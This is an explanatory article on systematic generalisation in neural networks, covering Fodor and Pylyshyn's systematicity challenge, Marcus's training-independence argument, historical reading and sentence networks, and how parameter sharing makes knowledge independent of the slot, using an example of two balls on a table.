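# Systematic generalisation in neural networks: applying what was learned in any slot and to every instance

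## What does it mean to generalise systematically about objects?

Systematic generalisation is the ability to apply what was learned from some arrangements of familiar parts to other arrangements of the same parts. The parts may be words in a sentence or objects in a scene. People do this so readily that they rarely notice. For example, someone who has watched one billiard ball bounce off a cushion expects the ball beside it to bounce the same way. Artificial neural networks, which underlie today's language and image models, do it inconsistently. Since the late 1980s, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued over whether networks can do it reliably and what it would show if they did.

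Two balls, one red and one blue, roll on a table with raised edges. A model receives the colour, position and velocity of each ball and has to predict where both will be a moment later. In the training examples, the red ball sometimes hits the edges, while the blue ball stays near the middle. After enough examples, the model predicts the red ball's rebounds very well. It then receives its first example of the blue ball heading for an edge.

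The training examples do not guarantee that a model will predict a rebound, although anyone watching would expect one. The rules "balls rebound", "red balls rebound and blue balls roll straight on" and "whatever comes first in the list rebounds" all fit the examples equally well. Which rule a trained model learns depends on its design and on what else the examples contained.

### Some vocabulary

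A neural network is a mathematical function that contains a great many adjustable numbers, its *weights*. It works in layers. A layer takes a list of numbers x (a vector), multiplies it by a grid of weights W, adds further weights b and puts the result through a fixed non-linear function σ:

h = σ(Wx + b)

The result h is a *hidden vector*, which the next layer takes as its input. The simplest input for the two balls is a single list of ten numbers: one for the red ball's colour, two for its position and two for its velocity, then the same for the blue ball. Each entry of W connects one input number to one hidden number, so different weights apply to the red ball's position and the blue ball's position.

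Training sets the weights by *gradient descent*. A loss L measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones. For each weight w the training program computes the slope of the loss, ∂L/∂w, and moves the weight a small step downhill, with η as the step size:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

It repeats this over many examples until the loss stops falling. The psychologist Gary Marcus based a well-known argument against ordinary networks on the fact that this procedure adjusts each weight separately.

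Many networks hold several vectors side by side instead of one long one, and *attention* is the usual means by which these vectors exchange information. From each vector the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v, using learned weights. Vector i then receives a blend of all the values, Σ_j a_ij v_j, in which the share a_ij is large where the query of i matches the key of j:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

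Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the division makes the shares add up to one. Attention is in effect a weighted lookup. The vector for the red ball can draw mostly on the vector for whichever ball is about to hit it, and very little on the rest. A *transformer*, the design behind large language models, stacks many layers of attention, each followed by a small network that processes every vector separately.

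A *slot* is one of several separate vectors in a network's state, each reserved for one object. A *type* is a kind of thing, such as a ball, and an *instance* is one particular thing of that kind, with its own state. A model of balls on a table has to apply what it has learned about the type, such as that balls rebound, to every ball, while keeping each ball's state, such as its position and direction, separate.

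### "John loves Mary"

The best-known statement of the problem concerns thoughts. In the 1980s, a movement in psychology called connectionism proposed neural networks as models of the human mind. In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that such networks could not account for what they named systematicity, the basic fact that a mind that can handle one arrangement of parts can also handle the other arrangements of the same parts.

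Their first evidence comes from language. Any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. (The better-known pair, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", comes from a book Fodor had published a year earlier.) A tourist with a phrase book, by contrast, can memorise one sentence without knowing how to say the other. On this account, speakers can say both because they build sentences out of reusable parts. Anyone who knows the words and the pattern "noun phrase, verb, noun phrase" can form both sentences.

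The same argument applies to thought as to language. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two mental representations must have the same parts too. The version of the argument most directly relevant to objects concerns animals without language. Fodor and Pylyshyn conjectured that their thought is also systematic. Otherwise, some animals could be trained to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle, but never the one with the triangle larger than the square.

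In a network with one unit per thought, the unit for "John loves the girl" has nothing in common with the unit for "the girl loves John", and training can produce either without the other. Finer units do not help if each one combines a thing with its role, because a feature for John-as-lover is then as unrelated to a feature for John-as-beloved as either is to "has a handle". The same applies to the table. A network with separate features for "rebounding ball in slot 1" and "rebounding ball in slot 2" has two pieces of knowledge for what a person knows as a single fact.

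Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could be systematic if its builder never installed one unit of such a pair without its partner. They objected that nothing in the theory of networks requires this policy, so the theory does not explain why all minds seem to follow it. In their view, the only known mechanism that would produce pervasive systematicity was a symbolic system, which builds its representations from parts according to rules. Networks might still describe how a brain implements such a system.

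Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, reads the claim that minds are systematic as a counterfactual about related thoughts, on which a person would not have the capacity for one unless she had the capacity for the other. The claim does not cover every pair of thoughts. Someone may be able to think that John loves John but not that John loves Mary, because she has no concept of Mary. Some philosophers doubt that systematicity exists at all, as Johnson did in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* (2004). Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted that they did not know exactly how systematic languages are, and set aside idioms such as "kick the bucket" as exceptions. The argument withstands much of this, because a theory that is compatible with no systematicity at all has yet to explain even patchy systematicity.

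### Symbols do not guarantee it either

A more damaging reply, which Kenneth Aizawa developed in a book, accepts both the fact and the standard of explanation, but uses that standard against symbolic systems. According to Phillips (2007), in the review *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, Aizawa took his standard from astronomy. Planets sometimes appear to stop and move backwards across the sky. Ptolemy's theory, which put the Earth at the centre, could reproduce this by adding smaller circles to the planets' paths, but nothing else in the theory required them. In Copernicus's theory, which put the Sun at the centre, the backward motion follows from the relative positions of Earth, planet and Sun, with no further assumption. By this standard, an explanation of systematicity should also follow from the theory without further assumptions.

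Symbolic theories fail this test as well. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, retell Aizawa's example of a machine that has the symbols John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but blocks the three reversed sentences. The machine can therefore represent John's loving Mary but not Mary's loving John, even though it builds every sentence from reusable parts with fixed meanings.

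A fully symbolic program can still fail to generalise across objects. For example, a simulation can store a separate position and velocity for each ball on a table, but contain the rule "if this is ball 1 and it touches an edge, reverse its velocity". Ball 2 then leaves the table because the rule applies only to ball 1.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) defend the 1988 argument in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They concede that one can contrive a symbolic system with such gaps, but only by dividing the terms into classes and writing a more complicated rule about which class may go where. Without that complication, the system allows all the rearrangements. They conclude that symbolic systems are systematic "by default" and networks are not. This seems right about the balls, since a line about ball 1 is longer than a line that covers any ball. But the claim is weaker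 than the original one, because it relies on a preference for simple rules, which is a further assumption about minds or about whoever writes the program.

Aizawa's standard also demands more of a theory of the mind than of an engineered system. A psychologist who adds the assumption that a network uses the same weights for every slot needs to give some reason why brains would be built that way, whereas an engineer can simply build it in. Aizawa's lesson for engineers is that separate representations of the objects are not enough, because the rules must also apply to every object.

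### Weak and strong systematicity

Connectionists mostly answered the challenge with networks that could handle sentences absent from their training data. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, asked how new those sentences really were and graded systematicity by their novelty.

*Weak systematicity* means handling new combinations of words when each word has already occurred in training in every position it occupies in the test. A network trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" needs only weak systematicity to process "Mary loves John", since Mary has already been a subject and John an object. *Strong systematicity* means handling a word in a position it never occupied in training. Hadley's example is a child at the zoo whose mother points and says "this is an otter". The child soon remarks that this otter is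 chasing the other one, although she has never heard the word as the subject of a sentence. Hadley placed *quasi-systematicity* between the two, extending weak systematicity to embedded clauses. A quasi-systematic system can process "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom" if Tom has already appeared as the object of a simple sentence like "Jane saw Tom".

Under this grading, some high scores show only weak systematicity. Mark St. John and James McClelland trained a network on simple active and passive sentences made from 10 nouns and 10 verbs, which allow 10 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 possible sentences. They trained it on 1,750 and tested it on the other 250, apparently chosen at random, and it interpreted 97% of the test sentences correctly. Hadley pointed out that a given noun fills a given position in a tenth of all the sentences, or 200. For training to have missed that noun in that position, all 200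 would have had to be among the 250 test sentences, which is almost impossible. The test was therefore one of weak systematicity. A random split of a small, complete set of combinations will nearly always have this defect.

Hadley's levels need some adapting before they apply to scenes. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) survey tests in language and vision and note that images have no agreed syntax, so "position" has no agreed meaning. In the ball scene, it could mean the slot that stores the ball, the ball's place on the table or its role in a collision (striking or being struck). They find that the vision benchmarks which vary an object's properties test for weak systematicity at most. In those benchmarks, for instance, colour always belongs to the inside of a shape and never to its outline.

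### Four demands on a model of objects

For objects, it is more useful to ask what has changed between training and test. The terms "systematic" and "compositional" often refer to generalisation across any of four kinds of change.

| Demand | What training contains | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar object in a new slot | Both balls meet the edges, but red is always in slot 1 and blue in slot 2 | Exchange the contents of the two slots |
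| One rule for several instances | Only the red ball ever meets an edge | Send the blue ball into an edge, then both balls at once |
| A held-out combination of familiar properties | Balls are red or blue and light or heavy, but no ball is both red and heavy | Let a heavy red ball collide with another |
| More objects or more steps | Two balls, ten time steps | Five balls, or a hundred steps |

A model passes the slot test exactly when reordering its slots reorders its predictions in the same way and changes nothing else. For example, if it turns the slot contents (s1, s2) into the predictions (y1, y2), it should turn (s2, s1) into (y2, y1). This property is called permutation equivariance. Of the four tests, this one comes closest to Hadley's strong systematicity.

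A model can meet that criterion perfectly and still fail with the blue ball. If it has tied rebounding to the colour red, it will predict that the red ball rebounds and the blue ball rolls off the table, whichever slots they occupy. It has not learned a rule for the whole type, even though its predictions do not depend on the slot. When both balls hit the edges at once, the model must also apply one rule twice in the same step without giving the red ball the blue ball's velocity. Keeping each object's properties together, and separate from those of other objects, is called *binding*.

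The held-out combination, heavy red balls, tests weak systematicity, since redness and heaviness have each occurred in training. If the training set held only light red balls and heavy blue ones, colour and weight would always vary together, and no learner could tell from the data which of them governs a collision. The training set must therefore include the other three combinations for the examples to support an answer about the fourth.

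Tests with more objects or more steps tend to require other abilities as well. Vegner and colleagues conjecture that weak systematicity does not enable a model to handle longer sentences, because a sentence longer than any in training must put at least one word in a new position. Similarly, a fifth ball in a scene has to go into a slot that training left empty. With more time steps, if the model feeds each prediction back in as the next input, its small errors accumulate, and its predictions may become inaccurate over a hundred steps even though it has the right rule.

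*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) offers some evidence that these distinctions matter in practice. It compared models that run as quantum circuits with ordinary neural networks on short stories about people who move around and pick things up, and measured several abilities separately. The two kinds of model came within 5% of each other on productivity, the ability to handle longer inputs, but differed by at least 10% on systematicity, the ability to handle new combinations. This is a single small comparison, but it shows that a score on one of these abilities is a poor proxy for a score on another.

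### Behaviour, explanation and representation

If a model passes all four tests, its behaviour is systematic, at least in the ways the tests measure. This leaves open why it behaves this way and what internal structure it has.

Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four would be the simplest way to store so small a language and would serve such a mind perfectly, but it would not explain why every one of these minds has all four sentences and none has only three. A similar example puts the balls on a track of ten cells, where each moves left or right and they can pass through each other. Each ball has 20 possible states and the pair has 400, so a table of 400 rows predicts everything without error. Deleting one row leaves the other 399 intact. If a program instead applies the same rule to both balls, damaging that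 rule makes its predictions for both wrong. The 1988 argument was about this dependence between capacities, and perfect scores cannot show whether a system has it.

Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that good behaviour alone never answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and they direct this point at Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who had announced that a trained network met it. They read the 1988 paper correctly, since Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that networks could behave systematically. But the behaviour still matters to someone who wants a model that works on unfamiliar scenes. An explanation of that behaviour is also of practical use to them, because no one can test every scene, and an explanation gives grounds for trusting the model on the untested ones.

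A model that behaves systematically may not have systematic internal representations. Duneau distinguishes a model whose internal structure follows the rules of combination from one that merely computes the same function. Vegner and colleagues similarly distinguish behavioural from representational systematicity. They complain that most benchmarks measure behaviour, while the benchmarks' designers invoke Fodor and Pylyshyn, who were arguing about representations. Passing a test is evidence of systematic representations only if a model could not pass without them, and tests can often be passed in other ways. The survey gives an example from animal research. Experimenters showed animals a pair of items, such as two red shapes, and rewarded them for choosing another pair that stood in the same relation. Success seemed to suggest that the animals grasped sameness, but further experiments found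 that some were responding only to how varied the set of items was.

A network's failure on a test is no easier to interpret than its success. One benchmark, COGS, asks a network to translate English sentences into logical formulas, including sentences with familiar words in new grammatical roles. A later team changed the format of the formulas but not their meaning, and the same networks did much better on new sentence structures, so part of the earlier failure came from the notation. A network can also contain information without using it. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that Kobayashi and colleagues trained on a task with a few hidden variables. The experimenters could read the variables off the network's activations, so in some sense it represented them. It still failed on new combinations, and succeeded only after the experimenters added a component that took those variables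 as an explicit input.

If researchers inspect a trained model and find one rebound rule that serves both balls, they know why this model passes the tests, but not yet why training produced the rule or whether a second run from different starting weights would produce it again. A network that has to use the same weights for every slot gives a stronger guarantee, because no training run can make it treat the slots differently.

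Judging whether a model generalises systematically requires knowing what was in its training data. This is easy to arrange with two balls but close to impossible with a large model trained on much of the internet. Vegner and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to models they have trained themselves.

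## Why does an ordinary network fail to carry knowledge from one position to another?

An ordinary network here means a *fully connected* one, in which a separate weight connects each input number to each hidden number and gradient descent sets all the weights. Researchers call each of these numbers a *unit*, which is "on" at 1 and "off" at 0. Some setting of the weights would make the network compute the rule that both balls rebound. But training on the red ball's rebounds does not lead to that setting, and the formula for the gradient shows why.

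In *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (1998), Marcus argued on these grounds that the networks then popular as models of the mind could not extend a universal rule to arbitrary new items. He gave a fuller account in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), and called the cause *training independence*.

### One weight at a time

Hidden unit i adds up its weighted inputs, a_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j + b_i, and puts the sum through σ. The weight w_ij affects the loss only through this sum, and raising the weight by a small amount raises the sum by x_j times that amount. So

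∂L/∂w_ij = δ_i x_j

where δ_i = ∂L/∂a_i, the *error signal* at unit i, measures how fast the loss rises with the sum. When x_j is 0 the product is 0, however large the error. If an input unit stays off throughout training, the weights leading out of it keep the small random values they started with. Marcus calls this input independence.

Something similar happens at the output. Let v_ki be the weight from hidden unit i to output unit k, let y_k be that output's value and let t_k be the correct value. With the usual loss for yes-or-no outputs,

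∂L/∂v_ki = (y_k − t_k) h_i

The correct values of the other outputs do not appear in this formula, a property called output independence. Suppose t_k is 0 in every training example. Then y_k − t_k is positive, and so is h_i if σ gives values between 0 and 1, as was common in the 1990s. Each training step therefore lowers the bias of unit k and every weight leading into it, until the unit stays off for practically any hidden vector.

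Marcus's copying task combines the two. A network with four input units and four output units, one of each per digit of a binary number, has to reproduce its input. The training examples are 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, and the test is 1111. The people Marcus asked answered 1111. The network's fourth input unit was off throughout training, so switching it on adds only a little random noise to the hidden units, and the first three outputs come out much as they would for 1110. The fourth output unit has learned to stay off. The network therefore outputs 1110, as Marcus generally found when he trained such a network only on numbers ending in 0.

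He did not regard this as a malfunction. The last digit is never 1 in the training data, so it is legitimate to infer that it will never be 1, although people draw a different inference.

A hidden layer does not help much. All the outputs draw on the same hidden units, so training on the first three digits may produce hidden units that would also be useful for the fourth. But the fourth output must still learn its own weights from those units, and its training examples only train it to stay off. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that, for a fully connected network, copying is one of many one-to-one mappings. The network would be just as easy to train if the output labels were shuffled so that, for example, the first digit had to appear in third place. Nothing in its design pairs the fourth input with the fourth output, or marks that pair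 as similar to the other three.

The failure can occur even when the units involved have been on during training. Marcus showed this with a network that had one extra input unit, a switch. The network had to copy the four digits when the switch was on and invert them when it was off, so that 1110 became 0001. He trained inversion on all 16 numbers but copying only on numbers ending in 0. The fourth input and output units had each been on in half of the inversion examples, yet the network still could not copy 1111.

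The result depends on spreading the number over several units. If a single input unit holds the whole number as its activation, and one weight connects it to a single output unit with no squashing function, then a weight of 1.0 copies every number, and a few examples are enough to learn that weight. But such a network can learn little else. For instance, it could not learn to turn a person's place in the phone book into that person's telephone number.

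### The same failure with two balls

In the table example, each ball has one input unit that is on when the ball touches an edge and one output unit that should come on when the ball has to reverse. The red ball occupies slot 1 and the blue ball slot 2. If only the red ball touches an edge during training, the training data contain just two patterns, (0, 0) → (0, 0) and (1, 0) → (1, 0). This is the copying task with two digits. When the blue ball reaches an edge, the input is (0, 1). The weights from its input unit are still random and its output unit has learned to stay off, so the network predicts that the ball will roll off the table.

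A more realistic input gives each ball's position and velocity as numbers, which are rarely all 0. Writing s1 and s2 for the contents of the slots, the hidden vector is

h = σ(W1 s1 + W2 s2 + b)

and the gradient for W2 is the error signal multiplied by the numbers in s2. The weights for the blue ball therefore do change. But the only examples of the blue ball's own motion show it rolling straight on. The red ball's rebounds also send error signals to W2, and from these it can learn only how the blue ball's whereabouts affect the red one. What W1 learns about edges stays in W1.

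The amount a network must learn rises quickly with the number of slots. A network with five slots has to learn about edges five times. To predict which ball strikes which, it may also need examples of each of the 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs of slots. Phillips gave the same explanation for sentences in *Strong Systematicity within Connectionism* (1994), arguing that a network must generally see every word in every position because the weights that process a word in one position are independent of those that process it in another.

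### Red squares and blue triangles

Using the same units for objects in every position could let a network carry knowledge between positions, but it would lose the information about which features belong to which object. Suppose a network has four units, for red, blue, square and triangle. A red square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue triangle is (0, 1, 0, 1). Together they switch on all four units, giving (1, 1, 1, 1). A red triangle and a blue square give the same pattern, so the network cannot distinguish the two pairs.

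In *A Perspective on Objects and Systematic Generalization in Model-Based RL*, van Steenkiste, Greff and Schmidhuber (2019) described this as one half of a dilemma for networks that model scenes. The other half is the failure with the balls. If each object gets its own set of features, the colours and shapes stay together, but the objects no longer have what van Steenkiste and colleagues call a *common format*, and knowledge does not transfer between them. They concluded that a fully connected network is unlikely to develop useful representations of several objects unless its design makes it use the same weights for different objects.

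Adding a unit for each combination, such as red-and-square, would remove the ambiguity. It would also bring back training independence, because the unit for a combination absent from training would never have been active. The dilemma comes from an argument in a short essay, not a proof about all networks, and the essay lists other possible solutions, such as attaching a grouping signal to each feature. Still, psychologists who modelled reading had encountered both halves of the dilemma, and the problem with combined units, more than twenty years earlier.

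### LOG, GLAD and SPLIT

In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland trained a network to pronounce one-syllable English words from their spelling. It learned 97.3% of its 2,897 training words, including most of the irregular ones. But it was poor at reading made-up words such as HEAN, which people pronounce easily. Critics took this as evidence that reading needs two mechanisms, one that applies rules and another that looks up known words.

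Plaut, McClelland and colleagues (1996), in *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading*, attributed this failure to the way the network encoded letters and sounds. They began with the simplest code, which has one slot for the first letter, another for the second and so on. L is in slot 1 in LOG, slot 2 in GLAD and slot 3 in SPLIT. Each slot has its own units and weights, so the network has to learn three times that L sounds like /l/. They called this the *dispersion problem*, because the code spreads a single regularity over many sets of weights.

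To avoid fixed slots, the 1989 network used a different code, in which units responded to groups of three neighbouring letters. LOG contains the groups _LO, LOG and OG_ (the underscore marks the edge of the word), while GLAD contains _GL, GLA, LAD and AD_. These two words and SPLIT have no groups in common, so what the network learns about L in one word again does not help with the others. In effect, the network learns each pronunciation from fewer examples than the size of the vocabulary suggests.

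The opposite extreme, a single set of letter units for the whole word, would store the fact about L only once, but it could not distinguish TOP from POT, or SALT from SLAT. Shared features likewise cannot distinguish a red square and a blue triangle from a red triangle and a blue square. Using the same network to read one letter at a time would work, as it did in the earlier program NETtalk, but Plaut and his co-authors rejected this for skilled reading because it is slow and sequential.

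Their compromise had three groups of units, for the consonants before the vowel, the vowel, and the consonants after it. English mostly fixes the order of sounds within each consonant group. If /s/, /t/ and /r/ all come before the vowel, they must come as /str/, so the network only has to indicate which sounds are present. A few extra units cover exceptions such as CLASP and LAPSE. A companion paper, *Reading Exception Words and Pseudowords* (Plaut, McClelland and Seidenberg, 1995), compared networks using this code with the old network and with people. The table gives the percentage of made-up words that each pronounced by the regular rules.

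| Made-up words | People | 1989 network | New networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on regular words (HEAN, from DEAN) | 93.8% | 60.5% | 94.2% |
| Based on irregular words (HEAF, from DEAF) | 78.3% | 53.5% | 69.8% |
| A second list (such as FRANE) | 88.6% | 51.0% | 88.8% |

The improvement is large, but reduced dispersion may not be the only cause, because the new code also removed another weakness in the old code for sounds. That weakness led to errors in single features of a sound, such as ending TIFE with /v/ instead of /f/. The new code still has separate units for L before the vowel and L after it, and the network learns about each separately. The designers used their knowledge of English syllables to reduce the number of positions until the training words covered nearly all of them, but they did not make the network carry knowledge from one position to another.

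### Elman's "boy"

Jeff Elman designed a network that reads a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word, keeping its previous hidden vector as a memory of the earlier words. Each word had its own input unit and its own output unit. Marcus trained this design on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", then gave it "a blicket is a". People continue with "blicket", but the network did not, even after Marcus had familiarised it with the word through sentences such as "the bee sniffs the blicket".

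Elman's reply, *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), distinguished two kinds of failure. One kind concerns features the network has never perceived, and he thought it harmless because animals fail in the same way. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop neurons that respond to horizontal edges, and Japanese speakers find it hard to tell r from l. This is a fair answer to the 1111 example, where the fourth unit had never been on, but it does not explain why the network with the copy-or-invert switch failed despite plenty of experience with the fourth digit.

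Elman considered the other kind, in which a familiar word appears in a new grammatical position, more important. This is Hadley's strong systematicity. Elman built a small artificial language with 1,030 possible sentences and drew a training set of 1,000 in which "boy" occurred as a subject but never as a direct object. He then measured how strongly the network predicted "boy" after "the girl talks to". After 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, it predicted other human nouns there far more strongly than "boy". After 10,000 steps, it predicted "boy" as well.

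The network had not seen "boy" in that position, but it had seen "girl", "Sue" and "Bob" there, and the training sentences used "boy" in many of the same ways as those words. In this language, for example, people eat and give things, while only animals chase or terrify. The network's hidden vectors for the human nouns became similar, and Elman argued that "boy" inherited the behaviour of the rest. In a second experiment, he trained networks on 22 sets of 20 to 5,000 sentences, keeping the total amount of training the same. The networks trained on larger sets performed better grammatically, even on six words that occurred equally often in every set.

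So a network can learn to predict a word in a position where it never appeared in training, provided that similar words appeared there. But this ability was fragile. When Elman continued training his network on the same sentences, it stopped predicting "boy" as an object. Training independence predicts this, because the correct value for the "boy" unit after "talks to" was always 0, so each further training step pushed its output down. Elman saw the retreat as an advantage, because some gaps are real (English speakers say "she melted the ice" but not "she disappeared the ice"). That is reasonable for grammar, but it also means that whether this network counts as strongly systematic depends on when training stops.

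Marcus replied that Elman had changed the task. After "the girl talks to", any human noun is acceptable, so the network only has to put "boy" in the right class. After "a blicket is a", only one word is correct, and the network has to copy it to the output. A model of the table needs both abilities, because it must treat the blue ball like any other ball and also work out the rebound from the blue ball's own position and velocity. Elman's experiment gives evidence of the first ability but does not test the second.

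### Overlapping codes

Elman also pointed out that giving each word its own unit is unrealistic. Real things share features, and if a new item activates some of the same units as familiar items, the weights from those units have already been trained. Both sides agreed that networks of this kind generalise through such overlap. Other connectionists added that a network can learn internal representations in which items that look unrelated share units, even if the raw input contains no overlap.

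In 1999, Marcus and his colleagues published an experiment with seven-month-old infants. The infants listened for two minutes to three-syllable sequences with one pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". They then heard new syllables in either the same pattern ("wo fe wo") or a different one ("wo fe fe"), and paid more attention to the pattern that was new to them. Marcus concluded that infants extract abstract rules. Connectionists responded that an infant's hearing may already register whether a syllable repeats an earlier one. Sequences of new syllables would then overlap with the old ones in the units for "same" and "different", and ordinary statistical learning could be enough to tell the patterns apart.

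This may be true of infants, but it is a weak defence of ordinary networks, because a unit that detects sameness for any pair of syllables, including new ones, already does what the copying network could not learn to do.

*Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) tested how far the encoding of the input alone can help a network recognise whether the parts of an item are identical. Suppose the items are pairs of letters and no training pair contains Y or Z. If each letter has its own unit in each position, swapping the units for Y and Z in the second position leaves every training example unchanged but turns YY into YZ. A learner that treats its units alike therefore has no basis for judging YY and YZ differently. The paper proves a result of this kind for a broad class of learners that includes deep networks trained by gradient descent. In its experiments, encodings in which letters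 share units allowed only partial generalisation to new letters.

### Networks wired for new positions

Two networks of the mid-1990s handled nouns in positions where they had never appeared in training, and one of these, Hadley's own, met his full standard. In *Strong Semantic Systematicity from Unsupervised Connectionist Learning*, Hadley and Hayward (1995) trained a network to build the meanings of sentences such as "Jane sees Bill who likes Mary". Only four of the language's 12 nouns appeared as both subject and object in training. After about 1,000 sentences, the network interpreted all 6,006 test sentences correctly. More than 2,000 of these had a noun in a new position, and some had relative clauses nested three deep, although the training sentences had never gone beyond one level. Hadley and Hayward repeated this with 100 different training sets and found no errors.

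Hadley and Hayward's learning rule strengthened connections between units that were active together. Marcus noted that rules of this type also have training independence, because a unit that is off contributes a factor of 0. The model's success must therefore come from its wiring. Each noun has a single concept node, which the designers connect, before training begins, to every agent role and every patient role through intermediate *binding nodes*. Given the correct meaning of each sentence during training, the network learns which word goes with which concept and in what order to fill the roles. It never has to learn that Jane can be a patient as well as an agent. Hadley and Hayward acknowledged this and presented their model as a synthesis of connectionist methods with a classical insight, not as a refutation of Fodor and Pylyshyn.

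Phillips built less into his network, but it could not process embedded clauses, which Hadley's full definition of strong systematicity also requires, as Hadley and Hayward pointed out. The network read three-word sentences one word at a time. It passed each word through the same weights whatever the word's position, and stored the word with a vector for its role. It then answered questions such as who performed the action. Phillips trained it on only 20 sentences with questions, using five nouns. When no noun had appeared in both noun positions during training, the network answered correctly for 92% of the new pairings of noun and position. When at least three of the five nouns had appeared in both, it made no errors. It also accepted nouns in the verb's position, which led Phillips to suggest that it was too systematic.

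## How does sharing parameters make knowledge independent of the slot?

Phillips's technique of *parameter sharing*, which uses the same weights for every position, also works for objects. The network uses a single matrix for both the red ball's slot and the blue ball's, instead of separate matrices W1 and W2. Whatever it learns about the contents of one slot then applies to the same contents in the other. The proof takes a few lines of algebra.

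### A layer that treats all slots alike

Take n slots with contents x_1, …, x_n, each a vector of the same length. For every slot i, a layer with shared weights computes

y_i = σ(A x_i + B s + b), where s = x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n

The matrix A processes the slot's own contents. The matrix B processes the sum of all the slots, which is how one object can affect another. A, B and the bias b do not depend on i.

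Let f turn (x_1, …, x_n) into (y_1, …, y_n). Then f is permutation equivariant if, for every reordering π of the slots,

f(x_π(1), …, x_π(n)) = (y_π(1), …, y_π(n))

The proof reorders the inputs so that each slot i receives x_π(i). The sum s has the same terms in a different order, so its value does not change. Slot i then produces σ(A x_π(i) + B s + b), which is y_π(i). A second layer of the same kind receives the reordered vectors and reorders its own outputs in the same way, so the property holds for a stack of any depth.

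Conversely, Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) proved in *Deep Sets* that a layer made of weights followed by σ is permutation equivariant only if it shares its weights in this pattern. Let W_ij be the weights from slot j to slot i. A reordering can move slot 1 to the place of any other slot, so all the W_ii must be equal. A reordering can also move any pair of different slots to the places of any other pair, so all the W_ij with i ≠ j must be equal. That leaves two matrices, one for a slot's own contents and one for the contents of the others. *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020) writes the layer in this form, which is the layer above with A + B and B, respectively, as the two matrices.

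Sharing parameters greatly reduces the number of weights. Eight slots of 16 numbers make 128 inputs and 128 outputs, so a fully connected layer needs 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights. The shared layer needs two 16 × 16 matrices, or 512 weights. Doubling the number of slots raises the fully connected layer's total to 65,536 but leaves the shared layer's at 512. Because the shared layer's number of weights does not depend on the number of slots, a network trained with eight objects can also run with nine.

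### What each object trains

Sharing also changes what the network learns from an example. Let a_i be the vector that slot i passes to σ, and let δ_i be its error signal. For the weight in row p and column q of A,

∂L/∂A_pq = Σ_i δ_i,p x_i,q

With shared parameters, all the terms of this sum train the same weight, whereas in a fully connected layer each would train a different one. An example with eight objects in eight slots therefore gives the shared weight eight training signals. The weight stays untrained only if feature q is off in every slot, so Marcus's training independence still applies to features but no longer to slots.

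In his copying task, if each binary digit has its own slot, A, B and b are single numbers, so the whole layer has only three numbers to learn. To copy 1010, 0100 and 1110, it has to produce a high output for every 1 and a low output for every 0, whatever the sum of the digits. A large positive A, a B near zero and a negative b achieve this, and with these values the layer also copies 1111. The pairing of each input digit with the output digit in the same place is now built into the design.

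When the parameters are shared, the red ball's rebounds off the table's edges train the same weights that process the blue ball. The network therefore can't learn that only the first ball in the list rebounds, but it can still learn that only red balls do. To prevent that, the designer has to train the network on balls of both colours hitting the edges, or leave colour out of the input.

### One store of knowledge for a line of text

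James McClelland, who worked on the reading networks that had to learn about L several times, described the problem and a remedy years before Marcus's argument. *Putting Knowledge in its Place* (McClelland, 1985) begins with an earlier model that recognised the four letters of a word at once, using four copies of its letter detectors and their connections. Whatever one copy learned stayed in that copy. Passing the letters through a single detector one at a time would solve the learning problem, but the letters would then no longer help to identify one another, which was the purpose of processing them together.

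McClelland's solution was to keep the knowledge in a central network and send it out to several local modules as they needed it. An ordinary connection multiplies the signal from unit j by a fixed weight. A *programmable connection* multiplies it by a second signal, which comes from the centre:

input to i from j = signal_j × signal_k

When the letters of SAND appear in one module, the central network recognises the word and switches on the connections from those letters to the unit for SAND in every module at once.

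McClelland's *The Programmable Blackboard Model of Reading* describes a simulation with two modules and 32 four-letter words. McClelland set the central connections by hand, so the simulation shows that two modules can use the same stored knowledge, but not that a network can learn it. The simulation also made errors because the letters from both modules arrive at the centre together, with no record of which module each came from. If SAND is on the left and LANE on the right, the centre also switches on the connections for LAND and SANE. In the left module, LAND then receives 3/4 as much input as SAND, compared with 9/16 when SAND appears alone.

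People make similar errors. In an experiment by Michael Mozer, participants briefly saw two words and reported one of them. Nearly half of their errors contained a letter that had migrated from the other word. McClelland had hoped to build a system with less of this interference, but came to count the errors in the model's favour. These errors are failures of binding. The layer with A and B keeps each slot's contents separate, because A x_i involves only slot i, and it pools the slots only in the term B s.

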